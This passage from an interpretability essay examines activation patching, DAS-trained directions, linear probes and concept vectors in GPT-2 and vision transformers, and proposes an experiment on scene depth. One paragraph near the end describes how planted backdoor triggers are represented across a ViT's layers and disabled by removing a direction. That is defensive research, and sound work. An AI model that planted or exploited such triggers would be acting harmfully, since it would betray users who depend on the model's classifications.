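| Trained direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

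The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream direction, it is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three attention heads that matter most for the task.

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and patching all the hidden units has almost no effect. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. The researchers also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

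In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions. They argue that a genuine direction usually has an ignored part too, because the states real inputs produce need not be at right angles to everything later weights ignore. In their example, the third unit of the small network has direction (0, 0, 1), and removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector keeps 20% of the effect, so even the genuine direction fails the test.

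However, this failure comes from the vector's reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. The test still can't rule out the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves the same rescaled vector and also passes. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so the network can show that unused pathways exist, but not whether the test detects them.

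Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch made the model predict the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the unpatched model is correct in 91.6%. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that a shift of 46.7% is large for one component, since three such components could change the prediction. Whether we call the effect weak or large, it is not evidence that the network uses the pathway to carry a feature if the pathway carries nothing in ordinary runs.

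This problem probably matters less for Sanghavi's patches than for patches inside an MLP. He patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions because everything earlier blocks wrote to a token has to pass through that token's residual state. When they checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2, they found no direction that left all later components unaffected. Sanghavi also patched all 196 patch tokens, so information could bypass the patch only through the class token.

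### Directions that outdo the whole state

In GPT-2, the trained direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens. Let D be the difference between the states of the two inputs, and let g be the gradient of the output, the direction in which a small change to the state raises the output fastest. For small changes, a patch along a unit vector d has the effect

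(d · D)(d · g)

and patching the whole state has the effect D · g. Suppose D is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1). The whole state has an effect of 1, but a direction halfway between D and g has an effect of 1.21. It moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, in which the two inputs don't differ at all. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21 and would move the state back.

Both trained directions in GPT-2 came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to change the model's output. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours mixtures like the one in this example. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on the last state of 14 language models. The median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of the whole state, the result was typically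 within about 3% of that target. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective, not the network.

The same problem appeared in six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Much of the excess came from changes in the attention weights, and holding those weights fixed removed 58% of it.

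Linear probes are less likely to cause this problem, because they are trained to predict accurately, not to produce large effects. For a sentiment direction in a language model, DAS scored 109.8% and logistic regression, a type of linear probe, scored 71.1%, on a scale where the whole state would score 100%. Directions found by taking the difference between two groups' average states had 88% of the whole state's effect, summed over the sites. Sanghavi's training method is therefore unlikely to have inflated his effect of 0.764. A probe may include some of a dormant direction by accident, but this could lower the later reading as easily as raise it.

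The greater weakness of the experiment is still that the probe changes from layer to layer. A lasting effect therefore doesn't show that the network carries one direction unchanged.

### Readable features and used features

To conclude that the patched direction represents scene depth, we also need to know that the probe found depth and not something that usually accompanies it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studied concept activation vectors (CAVs), the directions that linear probes learn when they classify images by whether a concept is present, and found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably show how well its direction captured the intended concept. The paper proposes other measures, such as whether the direction responds to the part of the image that contains the concept, and whether it still works after changes to the image.

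We can test a scene-depth probe in a similar way. Cropping a photograph slightly higher or lower moves a chair up or down in the image, but the chair's distance from the camera stays the same. If the probe's depth prediction for the chair changes much, the probe's direction partly encodes vertical position in the image.

Even a direction that correctly encodes scene depth may not affect the ViT's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can decode from a ViT with what the ViT uses. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid, and it learned to do so without error. They then trained probes to decode the total count from single tokens, and patched whole tokens between pairs of images.

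In one pair, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. Patching B's token from the first image into the second at an early layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, patching A's token had the same effect, even though A was in both images, so by then A's token evidently contained some information about the rest of the first image.

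| Token | Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe accuracy for the total count | Low | Rising, but still limited | Above 90% |
| Object | Can a patch change the answer? | Yes, by adding or removing an object | Yes, even if the object is in both images | No |
| Class token | Probe accuracy for the total count | Low | Above 90% | Above 90% |
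| Class token | Can a patch change the answer? | No | No | Yes |

Huang and Chang conclude that the layers where information is readable can differ from those where it affects the output. The clearest evidence comes from the final layers, where the count is readable in the object tokens but no longer passes from them to the class token.

The mismatch in the middle layers is less certain. The probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on only 750 images, while the patches only had to change the answer from one count to another. Rough information could be enough for a patch to work but too little for a probe to be accurate. Another experiment supports this explanation. Patching a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token seems to have contained something like "more than one".

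If scene depth behaved like the count, the ViT could have stopped using it by the layer where it is easiest to read. Sanghavi's patches could then persist from one probe to the next without affecting the classification.

### Whether a concept keeps its direction across layers

If middle-layer directions were stable, directions found separately at neighbouring layers should agree. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) tested this for concept activation vectors (CAVs) with a "consistency error". The test adds a concept's CAV to the state at one layer, runs the network to a later layer, and compares the result with the state produced by adding the later layer's own CAV for that concept. If the error is zero, the network turns the earlier vector into the later one.

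The concept activation vectors (CAVs) were more consistent across layers than random vectors, but not fully consistent. Even vectors that the researchers optimised for consistency had some error. The researchers suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of the same concept. In one network trained on synthetic images, the CAV for "cross" seemed to raise a class score at one layer and lower it at the next.

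A non-zero error is weak evidence of instability. In a non-linear network, the result of adding a vector depends on the rest of the state, so a single vector in a later layer will rarely match that result exactly for every image. The comparison with random vectors is more informative and shows that the concepts keep part of their direction. The reversed sign for "cross" matters more, because it means that the "same" concept can appear to have opposite effects when measured at two different layers.

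*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) found that the consistency error in a ViT was greatest at layers 5 and 6 and then fell to its lowest value in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the middle layers separate the finer details of each concept and the later layers refine them. If scene depth followed the same pattern, its direction would be least settled in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with Sanghavi's description. But these vectors mark the boundary of a concept, and a continuous property such as scene depth may behave differently.

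*Beyond Scalars* (2024) compared whole sets of concepts in several ViTs. In CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and an MAE, these sets changed in two stages, from layer 1 to 6 and from layer 6 to 11. As with DINOv2's phases, a direction could be stable within one stage and change in the other, though the boundary between stages may be at a different layer in Sanghavi's classifier.

*GCAV* (2025) trains a small network to give concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept similar outputs, whichever layer they come from, and to separate them from CAVs trained on random images. The outputs are useful for comparing explanations across layers, but their similarity is not evidence of a stable direction in the residual stream, because a flexible network can produce similar outputs from vectors that were originally at right angles.

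The strongest evidence for single directions in a ViT comes from planted backdoors. Karayalçin and colleagues disabled almost all of them by removing one direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The removal would work even if the trigger used that direction at only one crucial layer, so the result doesn't show that the trigger has the same direction at every layer.

Experiments on separate layers suggest that the representation of a backdoor trigger changes with depth. Each layer's direction was the difference between the average states of images with and without the trigger. Adding this direction to the class token of a clean image usually had no effect in the early layers, but over the next two or three layers it became enough to make the model choose the attacker's class. For triggers with a fixed pattern, shifting every token by its own difference vector worked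 even in the earliest layers. The trigger apparently starts as a collection of local features in different patches and only later becomes a single direction in the class token.

### Why a short-lived effect doesn't show an unstable feature

A short-lived patch effect also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is fragile. A stable feature can have a low patch effect if the patch creates a state that the feature never has.

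Suppose curve angles form the ring again. Photograph A has a curve at 30 degrees, with the state (0.87, 0.5), and B has one at 0 degrees, with the state (1, 0). Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 0.5), which lies outside the ring. The next block rescales every state to length 1, which gives (0.89, 0.45). The same probe along the first coordinate now gives a patch effect of

(0.894 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) = 0.21

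The block leaves every state on the ring unchanged, so the geometry is stable, but the effect of patching one coordinate falls by 79% in one step. Patching both coordinates would have kept the effect at 1. Self-correction in a real ViT could work similarly.

The counting ViT shows that patches can also stop working when no information has been lost. In the final layers, patching an object's token no longer changed the answer because the model had already passed the information on. Yet the count was easier to read from that token than in any earlier layer. Patching results alone could therefore suggest that the token had lost the information when it had only stopped affecting the answer.

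Sanghavi's result for layer 1 doesn't show that early features are fragile, because redundant copies of scene depth or a poorly chosen direction could also explain it.

### A test that could decide

A better experiment would compare the three geometric objects in the same photographs and separate the contributions of the network and the probes. It could use Sanghavi's ViT-B/16 and have six parts:

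1. Train several scene-depth probes at every layer from different random starts. Use the directions they share to build subspaces with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions.
2. Patch each subspace between pairs of photographs, in both directions. At every later layer, read the result with the original probe, unchanged, and with a new one.
3. Repeat the patches with the whole state of the same tokens and with random subspaces along which the states vary about as much.
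4. Repeat the runs with the outputs of the later attention sublayers fixed at their unpatched values, then with the MLP outputs fixed, and then with both fixed.
5. Measure how much each patch changes the ViT's own class scores.
6. Sort the patches of unaltered photographs by distance, calculate the average state for each range of distances, and compare the spacing of these averages from layer to layer.

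Fixing both kinds of output checks the method. The later blocks then cannot respond to the patch, so the original probe's reading must change by exactly the amount the patch added. Any other result would mean the code has an error.

The effect of patching the whole state is the standard for judging smaller patches, but it need not be 1 if the researcher leaves out the class token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching only part of a layer can have a larger effect than replacing the entire input. In one language model, patching the whole states of two words had an effect of about 120% at two layers. The researcher therefore has to measure the whole-state effect at each layer.

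The results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A patch along one direction lasts on the original probe, while random patches of the same size have little effect | Scene depth has a stable direction |
| The patch lasts on new probes but not on the original one, and the directions stay within the same few dimensions | Scene depth has a stable subspace but turns within it |
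| The average states keep their spacing, but patches along one direction fade | Scene depth has a stable curved set or occupies several dimensions |
| Patches fade normally but last when the MLP outputs are fixed | The later MLPs cancel the change |
| Patches fade normally but last when the attention outputs are fixed | The later attention sublayers cancel the change |
| Patches last on the probes but change the class scores no more than random ones do | The ViT carries scene depth but makes little use of it for these classes |

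Patching more dimensions would distinguish a curved set of states from a feature that needs several directions. A patch that covers all the dimensions of a curve moves a state from one point on the curve to another, so the change should last. If the average states also lie along a bent line within those dimensions, the set is curved.

Two photographs that differ greatly in scene depth usually show different objects too, so a patch from one to the other could change the class scores by carrying information about the objects. In computer-generated rooms, a researcher could move the back wall from 3 metres to 6 while keeping the furniture the same. If no patch changes the scores even then, the classifier doesn't rely on scene depth for those images, but scene depth could still have a stable geometry.

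The experiment would not need much computing power. The main patches would take 9,600 runs of the network, covering 20 pairs of photographs, 12 layers (0 to 11), five subspace sizes, four settings for the fixed outputs and both patching directions. The random controls would multiply that number, but only the linear probes would need new training.
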